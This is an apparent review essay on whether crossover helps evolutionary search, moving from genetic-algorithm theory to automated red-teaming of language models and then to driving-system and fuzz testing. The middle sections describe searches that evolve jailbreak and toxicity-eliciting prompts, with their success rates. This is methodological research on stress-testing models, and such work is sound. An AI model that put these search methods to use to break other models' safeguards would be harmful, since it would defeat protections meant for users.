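Some evolutionary algorithms have the same problem in a milder form. If carriers of A only double in number each generation, they take about seven generations to fill a population of 100. About 570 of the 700 children made in that time have parents without A, and without crossover, any B that appears among them is likely to be lost. Crossover could save a few hundred evaluations compared with this kind of search, but none compared with the single lineage. The measured benefit of crossover therefore depends partly on which mutation-only search it is compared with.

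Even Mitchell and colleagues' idealized genetic algorithm would be no faster than the single lineage in the A-and-B example, since its formula also gives 1,000 × (1 + 1/2) = 1,500 evaluations. It was faster on the Royal Road because it tested every block with each new string, whereas the hill climber changed one letter in one block at a time. In the A-and-B example, each mutation already has a chance of completing any missing part.

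### When one part blocks another

The answer changes if a search can't build B in a candidate that already has A. Suppose B takes two mutations, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. In a candidate without A, each mutation raises the score. In a candidate with A, the first mutation lowers the score, so a search that keeps only improvements discards the child that has it. A lineage that already has A therefore needs both mutations in the same child, which takes about a million evaluations.

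A population that keeps both kinds of candidate can find A in about 1,000 evaluations and build B elsewhere in about 2,000. Crossover then joins them within a few more evaluations, for a total of roughly 3,000 instead of a million.

Restarting might work nearly as well as crossover if A can still be added after B is complete. A tester could restart a single lineage until it builds B first, which should take several thousand evaluations. Crossover is harder to replace when B also blocks A. Jump has this property, because changing one of a peak's four 0s to a 1 lowers its score, while another peak may already have 1s at all four sites.

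Mitchell and colleagues designed a later Royal Road landscape with a similar obstacle. It has 128 sites in 16 blocks, and a string's score depends only on the largest group it has completed: one block, a particular pair, a particular four or a particular eight. A string that already has a pair gains nothing from a third block until it also has the fourth, although the same third block would immediately raise the score of a string with no complete blocks.

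On this landscape, the genetic algorithm and the hill climber took about equally long to complete a first block. The genetic algorithm was then much faster at completing a pair of blocks and a group of four, and about twice as many of its runs reached a group of four as the hill climber's. Neither completed a group of eight within a million evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues called the results preliminary.

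## How much does crossover contribute when language models are red-teamed?

Red-teaming searches have generally done somewhat worse when researchers removed crossover. But the experiments were small, and crossover usually meant asking a language model to merge two prompts. The model also rewrites the prompts as it merges them, so part of the benefit may come from the rewriting, which needs only one parent prompt.

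### Ways to cross two texts

Text has no numbered positions to swap, as bit strings and traffic scenes do, so researchers have tried several other ways to combine two texts. The table gives invented examples of what each method might produce from two harmless questions, "Where can I park near the station?" and "Is the museum near the station open on Monday?"

| Crossover | Possible child |
|---|---|
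| Cut both texts after the third word and swap the tails | Where can I near the station open on Monday? |
| Write a new text using only the parents' words | Can I park near the museum on Monday? |
| Join sentences with similar meanings | Where can I park near the station? Is the museum near the station open on Monday? |
| Swap features, such as the topic or the day | Where can I park near the station on Monday? |
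| Ask a language model to merge the parents | Is there free parking near the museum when it opens on Monday? |

*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) defines the cut-and-swap version of crossover for tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The child takes its tokens up to some position from one parent and the rest from the other. The result can be a text that ordinary sampling from the model would never produce. Suppose a model writes only two sentences, "The soup is hot" and "The beer is cold", equally often. If we draw two of its sentences at random and replace the last word of one with the last word of the other, half of the children will be "The soup is cold" or "The beer is hot". However, most texts that a language model would never write are nonsense, like the first child in the table.

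*STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, crosses descriptions of the test inputs instead of their words. Each description is a list of features, and crossover exchanges labels between two lists. The lists provide the fixed sites for crossover that sentences lack. However, the search can recombine only the features its designers thought to list.

A language model can also perform the crossover itself. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) put several parent texts one after another into a model's prompt and took its continuation as the child. The model needs no instruction to combine the parents, because it has learned to continue patterns. They used this method to evolve bit strings, formulas, English sentences, descriptions for image generators and Python code. They compared it to building a statistical model of the parents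 and drawing a child from it, which is close to what the compact genetic algorithm does with its table of frequencies. Other programs instruct the model to combine two parents.

### When a language model does the merging

Genetic recombination only rearranges what the parents have. A language model can add material that neither parent had, such as the word "free" in the last row of the table. Meyerson and colleagues count this as an advantage because the model can use outside knowledge to write better children.

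On the Jump landscape, crossover was useless until the population had spread over different peaks. Crossover by a language model does not depend on diversity in the same way, because a model that merges two nearly identical prompts can still write something new, in which case the merge works as a mutation.

A merge can also lose more than genetic crossover does. When two strings swap tails, every letter of both parents ends up in one of the two children. A merge produces only one child, and the model may leave out the phrase that made a parent successful or refuse to write the child.

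The main difficulty in measuring crossover's contribution is that a merged prompt may succeed either because it combines useful parts of both parents or because a capable model rewrote the text. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) favours the first explanation. It describes mutation as low-risk local exploration that tends to plateau, and crossover as a way to carry useful structure from one prompt to another. That is roughly what recombination does with Watson's modules, but the description is qualitative, and a model that rewrites a single prompt can also change its structure.

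### Twelve operators in ToxSearch

ToxSearch applies all twelve of its operators in every generation, so crossover and mutation can be compared within the same search. Shelar and Desell ran it ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the same 100 questions each time. Another copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new prompts. A prompt counted as top-tier if its toxicity score was at least 70% of the highest so far.

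Ten of the operators change one prompt at a time, and the other two are crossovers. Sentence pairing joins sentences with similar meanings from two parents, and fusion uses the language model to blend the parents into one prompt.

The table shows what happened to the prompts that four of the operators produced. The paper gives no figures for duplicates, but they are the prompts not counted under the other outcomes.

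| Operator | Top-tier | Lower-tier | Invalid | Duplicate | Top-tier share of valid new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairing (crossover) | 1.99% | 20.85% | 0.00% | 77% | 8.69% |
| Fusion (crossover) | 2.06% | 40.20% | 55.68% | 2% | 4.60% |
| Synonym replacement | 5.89% | 76.59% | 12.59% | 5% | 6.95% |
| Informed evolution | 8.28% | 45.96% | 43.98% | 2% | 14.95% |

The two crossovers, sentence pairing and fusion, had the lowest top-tier rates of all twelve operators, but for different reasons. More than three-quarters of sentence pairing's output duplicated existing prompts, probably because the method has little randomness of its own, so the same parents tend to produce the same child. Fusion rarely produced duplicates, but more than half of its output was invalid, meaning that the writing model refused, did not follow the instructions or wrote something other than a question.

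A program can recognise duplicates and invalid prompts from their text, without sending them to the model under test. So if evaluations take most of the resources, the last column is a better guide than the first. Sentence pairing did well on that measure, with one top-tier prompt for every 12 valid new ones, compared with one in 14 for synonym replacement. Fusion produced one in 22, the second-lowest rate of the twelve. Shelar and Desell write that sentence pairing had the highest rate, but their table shows a much higher one for informed evolution.

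Informed evolution, the most successful operator in ToxSearch, gives the writing model the ten highest-scoring prompts so far and has it write a new one. The ToxSearch paper lists it as a mutation, but Meyerson and colleagues call any operator with more than one parent a crossover, which would make this a crossover with ten parents. Its success may have come from always using the best prompts available rather than from combining them, since the other operators worked from a mixture of good and mediocre prompts.

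### How much the crossovers contributed

ToxSearch normally picks two parents per generation, one from the top tier and one from below it. It applies ten mutation operators to each parent and two crossover operators to each pair, so it attempts 20 mutations and two crossovers. When the best score stops improving or the average falls, it picks three parents and attempts 30 mutations and six crossovers. Crossover therefore accounts for 9% to 17% of attempts.

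At the rates in the paper's table, crossover would have produced roughly 4% to 8% of the new top-tier prompts. Over 50 generations, that is about 2 to 6 prompts per run, compared with 47 to 71 from mutation. Crossover's share of the new top-tier prompts would therefore be smaller than its share of the attempts, even though its parent prompts were slightly better. A normal crossover pair always includes a top-tier prompt, while only half of the prompts used for mutation are top-tier.

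These small numbers make the rates uncertain. Sentence pairing alone would have produced about one to three top-tier prompts per run, or 10 to 30 over ten runs. Its lead over synonym replacement in the last column could easily be due to chance.

Shelar and Desell tested all 66 pairs of operators for differences. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so they lowered the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.000758. For the top-tier rate, the only significant result was that replacing a hidden word beat sentence pairing (p = 0.000751). The nearly threefold gap between synonym replacement and the crossovers was not significant. They report no significant differences in the top-tier share of valid new prompts.

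The paper also describes crossovers as safer steps than mutations, because their children's scores changed less and varied less. Part of this difference comes from how the paper measures change. It compares a mutated child's score with its parent's score, but a crossed child's score with the average of its two parents' scores. Suppose the parents score 0.4 and 0.2, and every child scores 0.25. The two mutated children have changed by −0.15 and +0.05, and the crossed child by −0.05. The average change is the same for both operators, but only the mutations show variation, even though all the children have the same score.

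The crossovers' average change of −0.06 was also no smaller than that of four of the mutations. Informed evolution looks much worse, at −0.18, but there the paper subtracts the highest score among the ten prompts shown to the model, so almost any child would appear to be a decline.

A more serious limitation for someone looking for rare failures is that top-tier prompts were not especially extreme. The 437 different ones produced in the ten runs had an average toxicity score of 0.34 and a maximum of 0.60. An operator could produce many such prompts without finding the worst reply, or find it while producing very few.

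*Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) later compared two whole programs, ToxSearch and RainbowPlus, which rewrites prompts from an archive. Each program had a budget of about 1,000 evaluations per run. Over seven runs each, their highest toxicity scores did not differ significantly. The programs differ in too many ways for this to show what crossover does, but ToxSearch's two crossovers did not give it a clear advantage. The paper also tests a version of ToxSearch that groups prompts into species. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) had introduced that version without changing the operators.

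### Children limited to their parents' words

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Genetic Search in Discrete Spaces*, use a crossover that leaves the language model much less freedom. A small model trained for red-teaming writes each child one token at a time, choosing only tokens that appear in at least one of the two parents. At each step, mutation has a 1% chance of lifting this restriction for that token. The child therefore consists almost entirely of its parents' tokens, as in genetic recombination, although the model determines their order.

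At first, the restriction often led the model to repeat a few of the parents' words meaninglessly, which could raise the toxicity score. Kim and colleagues prevented this by removing each token from the permitted list once the model had used it.

They compared the method with several kinds of random sampling from the same writing model. For each method, they generated 1,024 prompts, collected five replies to each from the model under test, and averaged the toxicity scores a separate safety model gave the replies. The table shows averages over five runs. The writing model had trained against Llama 3.2 3B, so the other five models were new to it.

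| Model under test | Ordinary sampling | Best random sampling method | With crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Phi-4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Crossover beat ordinary sampling on the familiar model, but less random sampling did better still. On all five unfamiliar models, crossover beat every random sampling method. Beam search, a non-random method that keeps the most likely texts, scored higher than crossover on two of them, but its prompts were much less varied.

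The advantage was less consistent when Kim and colleagues trained the writing model against Llama 3.1 8B instead. Crossover then led on three of the five unfamiliar models, by a large margin on Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 but only by 0.39 to 0.38 on the third. Kim and colleagues think the search does better on unfamiliar models because it can adapt by building new prompts from ones that have already worked.

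The comparison with ordinary sampling is close to an ablation of crossover, because the parents affect a child only through the list of tokens the writing model is permitted to use. Without that list, every new prompt would be an ordinary sample. The results therefore suggest that reusing words from successful prompts helps, at least on unfamiliar models. They don't show that two parents are necessary, because a list made from one successful prompt would also reuse its words. The averages also describe typical prompts and don't measure how many evaluations each method would need to find a particular rare failure.

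The same crossover works well on the travelling salesman problem, which *Sex as an Algorithm* gave as a case where recombination is hard to define. The child route uses legs from its parents' routes whenever possible. With 500 cities and 1,000 candidate routes, the best route was on average 0.32% longer than the reference solution, compared with 1.83% for ordinary sampling. A leg between two cities has the same length in every route, so a short leg stays short when a child inherits it. The results for prompts may be more mixed because a word's effect depends much more on the words around it.

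### Searches with crossover removed

Counting each operator's successes can miss part of its contribution, because a prompt made by crossover may score badly and still be an ancestor of the best prompt in the run. To measure what crossover adds to the whole search, researchers have to remove it and run the search again. Three papers on bypassing models' safeguards include this ablation.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* that, on GPT-4o-mini, an equal mix of crossover and mutation made faster progress than the same number of mutations alone, and that crossover alone was slowest. However, they ran each version only five times and show the result only as a plot. When Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) removed crossover in *REPRO*, their search's successes on 50 test cases fell from 50 to 45 with GPT-4o-mini and from 49 to 45 with Llama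 3.3 70B. They ran each version once, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In tests on web-browsing agents that used GPT-4o, the average success rate fell from 53.0% to 41.3% without crossover and to 49.0% without mutation, but these averages have no margins of error.

All three searches did worse without crossover, which is some evidence that it helps. But each team was testing a method that it had designed, and an ablation is more attractive to publish if every component turns out to be useful. (Alotaibi and Ahmed do report that one of their other components made no measurable difference.)

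Alotaibi and Ahmed's result with GPT-4o-mini depends on five test cases that the search solved only with crossover. If crossover made no difference, each of these cases would have been equally likely to favour either version, and all five would have favoured the same version one time in 16. That is more often than the usual significance threshold of one in 20, so this test could not have found a five-case difference significant, even if it was real. Repeatedly resampling the 50 cases gives a range of 2 to 18 percentage points for the loss from removing crossover. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat their ablations as directional evidence, which seems right.

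The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the most useful for separating the effect of crossover from that of rewriting. Every version produced ten new prompts per round, and a language model wrote both the mutations and the crossovers. The version that mixed the two was fastest. If crossover were just another way to rewrite a prompt, ten crossovers should have done about as well as ten mutations, and mixing them should not have helped. The result suggests that the two operators contribute different things, but a greater variety of instructions to the model might instead explain it, whether or not any of them involves a second parent. One way to check would be to keep the crossover instruction and replace the second parent with an unrelated prompt.

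An ablation also can't show that crossover is irreplaceable. Designers usually choose the population size, selection rule and other operators to suit the full method, so a mutation-only search with its own settings might recover some of the loss. The mutation-only hill climbers on the Royal Road, for example, differed enormously from one another. In the web-agent experiment, a version that replaced both crossover and mutation with fuller records of past attempts reached 50.8%, well above the 41.3% for the version that lost only crossover. Something other than recombination could therefore supply most of the same benefit.

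Comparisons with random testing don't show how much crossover contributes either. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) ran more than a million tests on language-model applications, including assistants for cars. Guided searches found substantially more failures than random search in nearly all of the 18 configurations. But guided search differs from random search in its scoring and selection as well as its operators, so a guided search without crossover might have done nearly as well.

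The ablations also mostly involve failures that are easy to find. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, at least half of the successful searches finished within three rounds, with or without crossover. The two versions differed only on a few hard cases, which matter most for rare failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that they would need between 93 and 140 test cases to reliably detect differences of the size they saw. An experiment of that size would be small compared with a million tests, and it would be more informative if all the cases were hard.

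## Is diversity in the population what makes crossover work?

Crossover can only combine differences between parents, and selection removes those differences as the descendants of the best candidates take over the population. On the Jump landscape, theorists could prove large speedups only when something kept the parents very different from each other. A search that uses crossover may therefore need a way to maintain diversity. Results from simulated organisms support this idea, but experiments on language models haven't separated the benefit of diversity from that of crossover.

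### Mating at borders and inside groups

Cooper and Kerr (2016), in *Evolution at ‘Sutures’ and ‘Centers’*, simulated organisms on a 70-by-70 grid, with at most one organism at each point. At each step the program picks a point at random. An organism there dies with a probability that depends on its genotype. If the point is empty, two parents produce a child to fill it. With local mating, the first parent is one of the empty point's four neighbours, and the second is one of the first parent's four neighbours. With global mating, both can come from anywhere. Cooper and Kerr combined each kind of mating with four recombination rates, from none to free mixing, and ran each combination 155 times.

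Populations started at 0000, which survives a step with probability 0.6. Genotypes 1100 and 0011 survive with probability 0.85, 1111 with 0.9, and all others with 0.2. Mutation alone has to cross one valley of low-survival genotypes to reach 1100 or 0011 and a second to reach 1111. Recombination can skip the second valley by combining 1100 and 0011 into 1111, as in Crona's four-site example.

With global mating, a low rate of recombination shortened the time 1111 took to become established, but a high rate lengthened it. With free mixing, 1111 rarely became established within the time limit. With local mating, every rate of recombination shortened the time.

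Part of the reason is that a well-mixed population rarely contains both intermediate peaks, 1100 and 0011, for long. In a typical global run, one had almost taken over after 100 rounds of 4,900 steps each. Under local mating, types spread slowly outwards from where they arise. In a typical local run, both peaks existed by round 150, and by round 200 their territories had met at borders that Cooper and Kerr call "sutures". At the recombination rate in these runs (0.1 between neighbouring sites), about one child in 25 from a mating across the border is 1111, whereas mutation turns 1100 into 1111 in about one birth in 250,000.

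Mating can then break up the new 1111. It lives 1.5 times as long as 1100 on average, but in a well-mixed population its mates are nearly all 1100. By the rule for two-site valleys, it can spread at a recombination rate of 0.1 but not with free recombination. On a grid with local mating, 1111 individuals in a small cluster mate mostly with each other, so their children stay 1111.

Cooper and Kerr call the inside of such a cluster a "center", and they tested how it affects the crossing of a two-site valley. Whenever a rare double mutant chose a mate of its own type, they replaced that mate with a random member of the population. Without the protection of same-type mates, frequent recombination kept the population from crossing the valley under local mating too.

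For a tester who needs to see a failure only once, the borders matter more than the protected interiors. The local populations usually produced both their first 1111 and their first surviving 1111 sooner. This advantage came from recombination, which local mating helped by keeping different parents available. Discoveries by mutation started later under local mating, so they can't explain it.

Cooper and Kerr designed this landscape so that its lower peaks could combine into the highest one. They also tried the two mould landscapes, with 15 runs per setting. Global mating again made recombination harmful on both. With local mating, recombination never slowed adaptation on the landscape where lower peaks can combine into a route to the highest peak, and it sometimes helped. On the other landscape, populations still took longer to reach the best genotype with free recombination, so keeping a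 population diverse doesn't help much if its members have nothing useful to combine.

The mutation rate matters too. If it is too low, one peak takes over before the other appears, and if it is too high, mutation reaches the top without recombination. Local mating widened the range of rates in which recombination was useful. The protection didn't require complete isolation, since it persisted when one mating in 100 was global.

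### An archive with a place for each kind of prompt

A program that tests AI systems can protect different kinds of candidates from each other without a physical grid. Quality-diversity search does this by sorting candidates by kind and keeping the best of each kind in an archive. A new candidate competes only with the archived candidate of its own kind, so one very successful kind can't take over the archive.

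*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to language models. Its main archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of prompt.

1. The program picks a prompt at random from the archive and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's category and then to fit its style.
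3. If the result differs enough from its parent, the program sends it to the model under test.
4. A judge, also a language model, compares the reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. The prompt with the less safe reply keeps the cell.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archived prompts drew unsafe replies from two Llama models, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

Each prompt in Rainbow Teaming has one parent, so the search doesn't use crossover, but diversity still helped it. Samvelyan and colleagues found that it did better than a version that ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch, and better than one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. A prompt that works for one category may need only small changes to work for another, so a varied archive gives mutation more places to start. If a search that does use crossover improves when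 its population becomes more varied, mutation may therefore be responsible for the whole improvement.

The later archive methods also mostly leave out crossover. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell but makes new ones by mutating a single parent. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the archive to store training examples for models that write prompts, and doesn't cross the prompts. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) lists a crossover rate of 0.7, but the published algorithm uses only mutation, and there is no comparison without crossover.

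Rainbow Teaming is based on an algorithm called MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which introduced the algorithm, suggested crossover as a variant for others to test. It proposed that crossover might work best between candidates in nearby cells. For example, tall, thin creatures would mate only with other tall, thin creatures.

### Crossover switched on and off

*Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith, 2026) provides a cleaner test of crossover inside an archive. It evolves controllers for three simulated walking robots. Each genotype is a list of about 19,000 numbers that set the connection strengths in a neural network. The archive has 1,024 cells for different ways of moving, and each run makes about a million evaluations.

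The basic search adds random noise to one parent. The team's crossover mixes two parents by copying stretches of about ten numbers from each in turn, and the program applies it to half the children. The table gives the average total fitness of the archive over 20 runs, in thousands.

| Robot | Noise only | Noise and crossover | Noise and directional variation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,962 | 2,222 | 2,177 | 2,273 |
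| Hopper | 825 | 849 | 841 | 864 |
| Walker2d | 660 | 681 | 820 | 908 |

Vassiliades and Mouret introduced directional variation in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018). It moves one parent along the line joining it to a second parent, so it already uses information from two candidates. They found that it sped up MAP-Elites on a toy function, a robotic arm and a six-legged robot. They argue that it works because the best candidates in different cells often share much of their genotype.

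Adding crossover to directional variation significantly improved the archive on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but not on Hopper. It also improved the fittest controller by an average of 6.4% across the three robots. Crossover did less well without directional variation. On Walker2d, it raised the archive's total only slightly, and the fittest controller was a little worse on average than with noise alone.

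On Walker2d, and to a lesser extent on Hopper, the search did better without the new crossover at first, but worse later. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that the early archive contained few good parts to exchange. On the Mount Fuji landscapes, recombination instead helped early and trapped populations later. The archive probably explains much of the difference. It can't collapse onto one peak, and a bad child can't displace a better candidate, so a failed crossover wastes only one evaluation.

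Because only the operators changed, the experiment is good evidence that crossover can help a search that already has a way to stay diverse. We can't tell from it whether crossover would have helped less without the archive. The result also may not apply to prompts, which lack the fixed positions that these controllers have.

### Species of prompts

An archive needs categories chosen in advance. Speciation instead groups similar candidates as they appear and controls which groups can be crossed with each other. Shelar and Desell added speciation to ToxSearch in January 2026.

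The speciated program calculates the distance between two prompts by giving 70% weight to their difference in meaning and 30% to the difference between their replies on eight moderation scores. Each species' leader is its highest-scoring member. A new prompt joins the species with the closest leader if the distance is below a fixed limit. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool, where it may later help form a new species. Each species keeps at most 25 prompts. If a species supplies parents for seven generations without improving, the program stops using it.

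In the first results, the highest toxicity score over five runs was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the prompts found with species covered more topics. But both scores are the best of five runs, so one lucky run could account for much of the gap. ToxSearch without species had reached 0.60 in an earlier ten-run experiment. Elsewhere, the paper gives the maximum with species as 1.0, without explaining the difference. The two versions also ran for the same number of generations but may not have used the same number of evaluations.

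The gain didn't reappear in June, when Shelar and Desell ran each version seven times with about 1,000 evaluations per run. The effect size in the paper implies that the search without species reached the higher peak in 38 of the 49 possible pairs of runs, one from each version. This difference was not significant, but the best score found so far by the search without species was significantly higher over the run as a whole.

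Speciation also didn't make the 50 most toxic prompts significantly more varied than in ordinary ToxSearch, on either of two measures. So we can't learn much from this experiment about what greater diversity would do for crossover. RainbowPlus, which doesn't use crossover, produced more widely spread top prompts in each of its seven runs than either version of ToxSearch did in any run.

When four computer processes shared the work, the median number of species at the end rose from 19 to 40, but the highest toxicity didn't reliably change either.

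### The November comparison

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, then compared a search without species to searches that formed species in four different ways. They ran each version ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. Fitness this time was the score a moderation system gave the reply for illicit content.

Two versions grouped prompts by similarity in meaning, and the other two by whether a language model judged that each prompt implied the other. For each measure, one version grouped prompts around a leader and the other linked them in chains, so two very different prompts could end up in the same species if enough intermediate prompts connected them.

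| How the search forms species | Median number of species | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No species | – | 0.60 |
| Similar meaning, leaders | 89 | 0.69 |
| Similar meaning, chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Mutual implication, leaders | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Mutual implication, chains | 2 | 0.80 |

The estimated advantage of chains over leaders was 0.050 when the search grouped prompts by meaning, with a 95% interval from −0.113 to 0.215. When it grouped them by mutual implication, the estimate was 0.156, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.315. Both intervals include zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that chains are better. Shelar and Desell give no interval for the comparison with the search without species. The best prompts became less varied in meaning over time in every version, including those with dozens of species.

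The version in the last row tied for the highest score, even though one species contained 99.5% of the grouped prompts in its median run and the search was hardly divided. Separate species can't have been necessary for that score. The two versions that used chains also kept every evaluated prompt as a possible parent unless its species had stopped improving. The versions with leaders retired some prompts, and the search without species chose parents only from an elite pool. Keeping more possible parents might matter more than dividing them into groups. Shelar and Desell say that they compared whole configurations and didn't isolate the effect of grouping.

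None of the three speciation studies removed crossover, so they can't separate its effect from that of diversity. Separating the two effects would take four versions of the search, with and without species, and each of those with and without crossover. If crossover depends on the diversity that species maintain, removing it should harm the search with species more than the search without them. Cooper and Kerr's experiment had this design, with local mating in place of species.

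With language models, ten runs of each version in the four-way test would take about 800 hours on one high-end graphics processor, based on the 18 to 22 hours that speciated runs typically took in the November study. Ten runs of each might also be too few. The intervals above are about 0.33 wide for a single difference between versions. The four-way test would compare two differences, so with similar variation between runs its interval would be about 0.46 wide, nearly half of the scoring scale.

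### Parents from the same group or different groups

Speciation can keep a population diverse while crossover still combines parents that are nearly alike. ToxSearch normally takes both parents from one randomly chosen species. If the average score stops rising, it takes them from the best species. It mixes species only when the best score has stalled, drawing three parents from randomly chosen species.

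Crossover has little to add when the parents are similar. In one published pair from the November study, the first parent asks how to use mindfulness meditation to control one's thoughts and emotions, and the second paraphrases the first. ToxSearch's sentence-pairing crossover put one question after the other. In an example from the June study, two questions that differed only in their first word each scored 0.48, and the child that joined them scored 0.01. ToxSearch scores each prompt only once, so chance may explain part of that drop.

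Very different parents give crossover more varied material to combine, but the child may still be no better than its parents. Another example from June blends the meditation question with one about breaking into people's accounts. The child covers both subjects and scored 0.0170, compared with 0.0166 and 0.0167 for its parents.

On Cooper and Kerr's main landscape, when parents from different groups mate and their genes mix freely, about three-quarters of the children land in the valley and one in 16 reaches the top. Mating within a group mostly reproduces what the group already has. A tester looking for a first hit should accept many bad children to get an occasional jump, provided the landscape has peaks that combine well.

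No published ToxSearch comparison changes only whether parents come from the same species or from different ones. Matings between species happen mainly when the search is stuck, so comparing their success with that of matings within a species would be unfair. The closest evidence is the tie between the two November versions that used chains. When Shelar and Desell tried the grouping methods on a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off-topic for their species when the method compared meanings, and 80.6% were off-topic when it used mutual implication. Parents from the same species would therefore usually share a topic in the version that compared meanings and often have different topics in the other, yet both versions reached a median of 0.80. But crossover makes only a small share of ToxSearch's new prompts, so even a large difference between the two kinds of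 mating could have gone unnoticed.

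## What has the testing of driving systems and software shown about crossover?

Software testers have compared how many bugs otherwise identical searches find with and without crossover. On average, crossover has made little difference, but it has helped more when the cut points followed the structure of the input, and a few bugs turned up mainly or only with it. The driving studies described here can't isolate the effect of crossover because none of them ran the same search without it.

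### How a traffic scene evolves

The list that describes a traffic scene can include the shape of the road, the positions and speeds of other road users, and the weather. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) builds a road from segments, each with an angle and a length. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) surrounds the tested car with three other vehicles, each with its own genotype.

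Time to collision is a common measure of how close a scene came to a crash. It is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For example, a gap of 12 metres closing at 6 metres per second gives two seconds. This time shrinks gradually as a scene becomes more dangerous, so it can guide the search long before anything crashes.

*SimFusion* (2026) uses a typical loop.

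1. Spread the first scenarios widely over the possible values, then simulate and score them.
2. Choose parents in small tournaments that favour high scores but preserve some variety.
3. Cross pairs of parents, for example by recombining the speed of the tested car and the distance to a pedestrian.
4. Shift some of the numbers at random.
5. Replace any child that repeats an earlier scenario, so that it doesn't cost a simulation.

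The crossover in step 3 doesn't simply swap numbers. For parent values x₁ and x₂, it draws a random number β, usually close to 1, and makes the children

½[(1 + β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂] and ½[(1 − β)x₁ + (1 + β)x₂].

If the parents drive at 40 and 60 km/h and β is 0.8, the children drive at 42 and 58. If β is 1.2, they drive at 38 and 62. Some versions then randomly swap the two values between the children, which mixes the parents properly. Without that swap, each child stays close to the same parent in every value, and the operator behaves more like a mutation whose size depends on how different the parents are.

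### Genetic algorithms against random driving tests

*CORTEX-AVD* (2025) compared a genetic algorithm with random sampling to test whether the algorithm produces more collisions and near misses. Each method got 18,000 simulations of two vehicles meeting at an intersection. The whole experiment took about 135 hours, or 13.5 seconds per simulation. Like the comparisons of guided and random search on language models, this one can't show what crossover contributes.

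*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) compared random testing, a genetic algorithm and two other searches, with a budget of 11,000 for both the random tests and the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm had a crossover probability of 75% and a mutation probability of 5%. It did significantly worse than the paper's own method, which combines neighbourhood search with simulated annealing, two techniques that normally alter one candidate at a time. The two searches differ in much more than their use of crossover, so the result doesn't show that crossover was the cause.

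Crashes in a simulator aren't always rare. In that study, the share of random scenarios that ended in a crash ranged from 2.5% to 81% across five sets of tests. If a search beats random testing when 81% of random scenarios crash, we learn very little about how well it finds rare failures.

*From Conflicts to Collisions* reports the number of search steps before the first collision, which is the most important measure here. The first stage of its search uses crossover and mutation, each with a probability of 0.4, to find scenes in which vehicles get in each other's way. The second stage mutates the most critical of these scenes to produce a collision. The paper compares the method with two earlier programs, AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, and includes two ablations. One removes the whole first stage, including crossover, and the other replaces targeted mutations with random ones. Neither removes crossover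 alone, so its separate contribution is unknown.

This gap would take little work to fill. A team that already has such a search could set the crossover probability to zero, use mutation to produce the children that crossover would have produced, and run the search again.

### Splicing two files

Fuzzing automatically feeds altered inputs to a program to make it crash or misbehave. Many current fuzzers descend from American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. *Registered Report* (Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, 2022) describes how AFL works. It changes a saved file, runs the program on the changed file and records which jumps the program makes between blocks of code. If the changed file causes a new jump, or repeats an old one a notably different number of times, AFL saves it as a possible parent.

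AFL therefore rewards novelty instead of searching for a single highest score. Its saved files stay varied, much as in a quality-diversity archive, so crossover should work well in fuzzers.

Crossover in fuzzers is called splicing. AFL joins part of one saved file to part of another, then makes between 2 and 128 further random changes to the result, so those changes may be the reason a spliced file succeeds. By default, AFL splices only after a full pass through its saved files has found nothing new. Splicing itself is also a drastic change. *ZTaint-Havoc* (2025) measured how far each operator in AFL++, a successor to AFL, moves a file from its parent, and splicing moved it furthest on every program tested.

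Fioraldi and colleagues planned to compare AFL's late splicing with a version that splices routinely, as one of its ordinary mutations. FuzzBench's *splicing report* gives the results after 23 hours on 25 programs with known bugs, with 15 to 20 runs per version on most programs. Routine splicing found 287 different bugs in total, and late splicing found 259.

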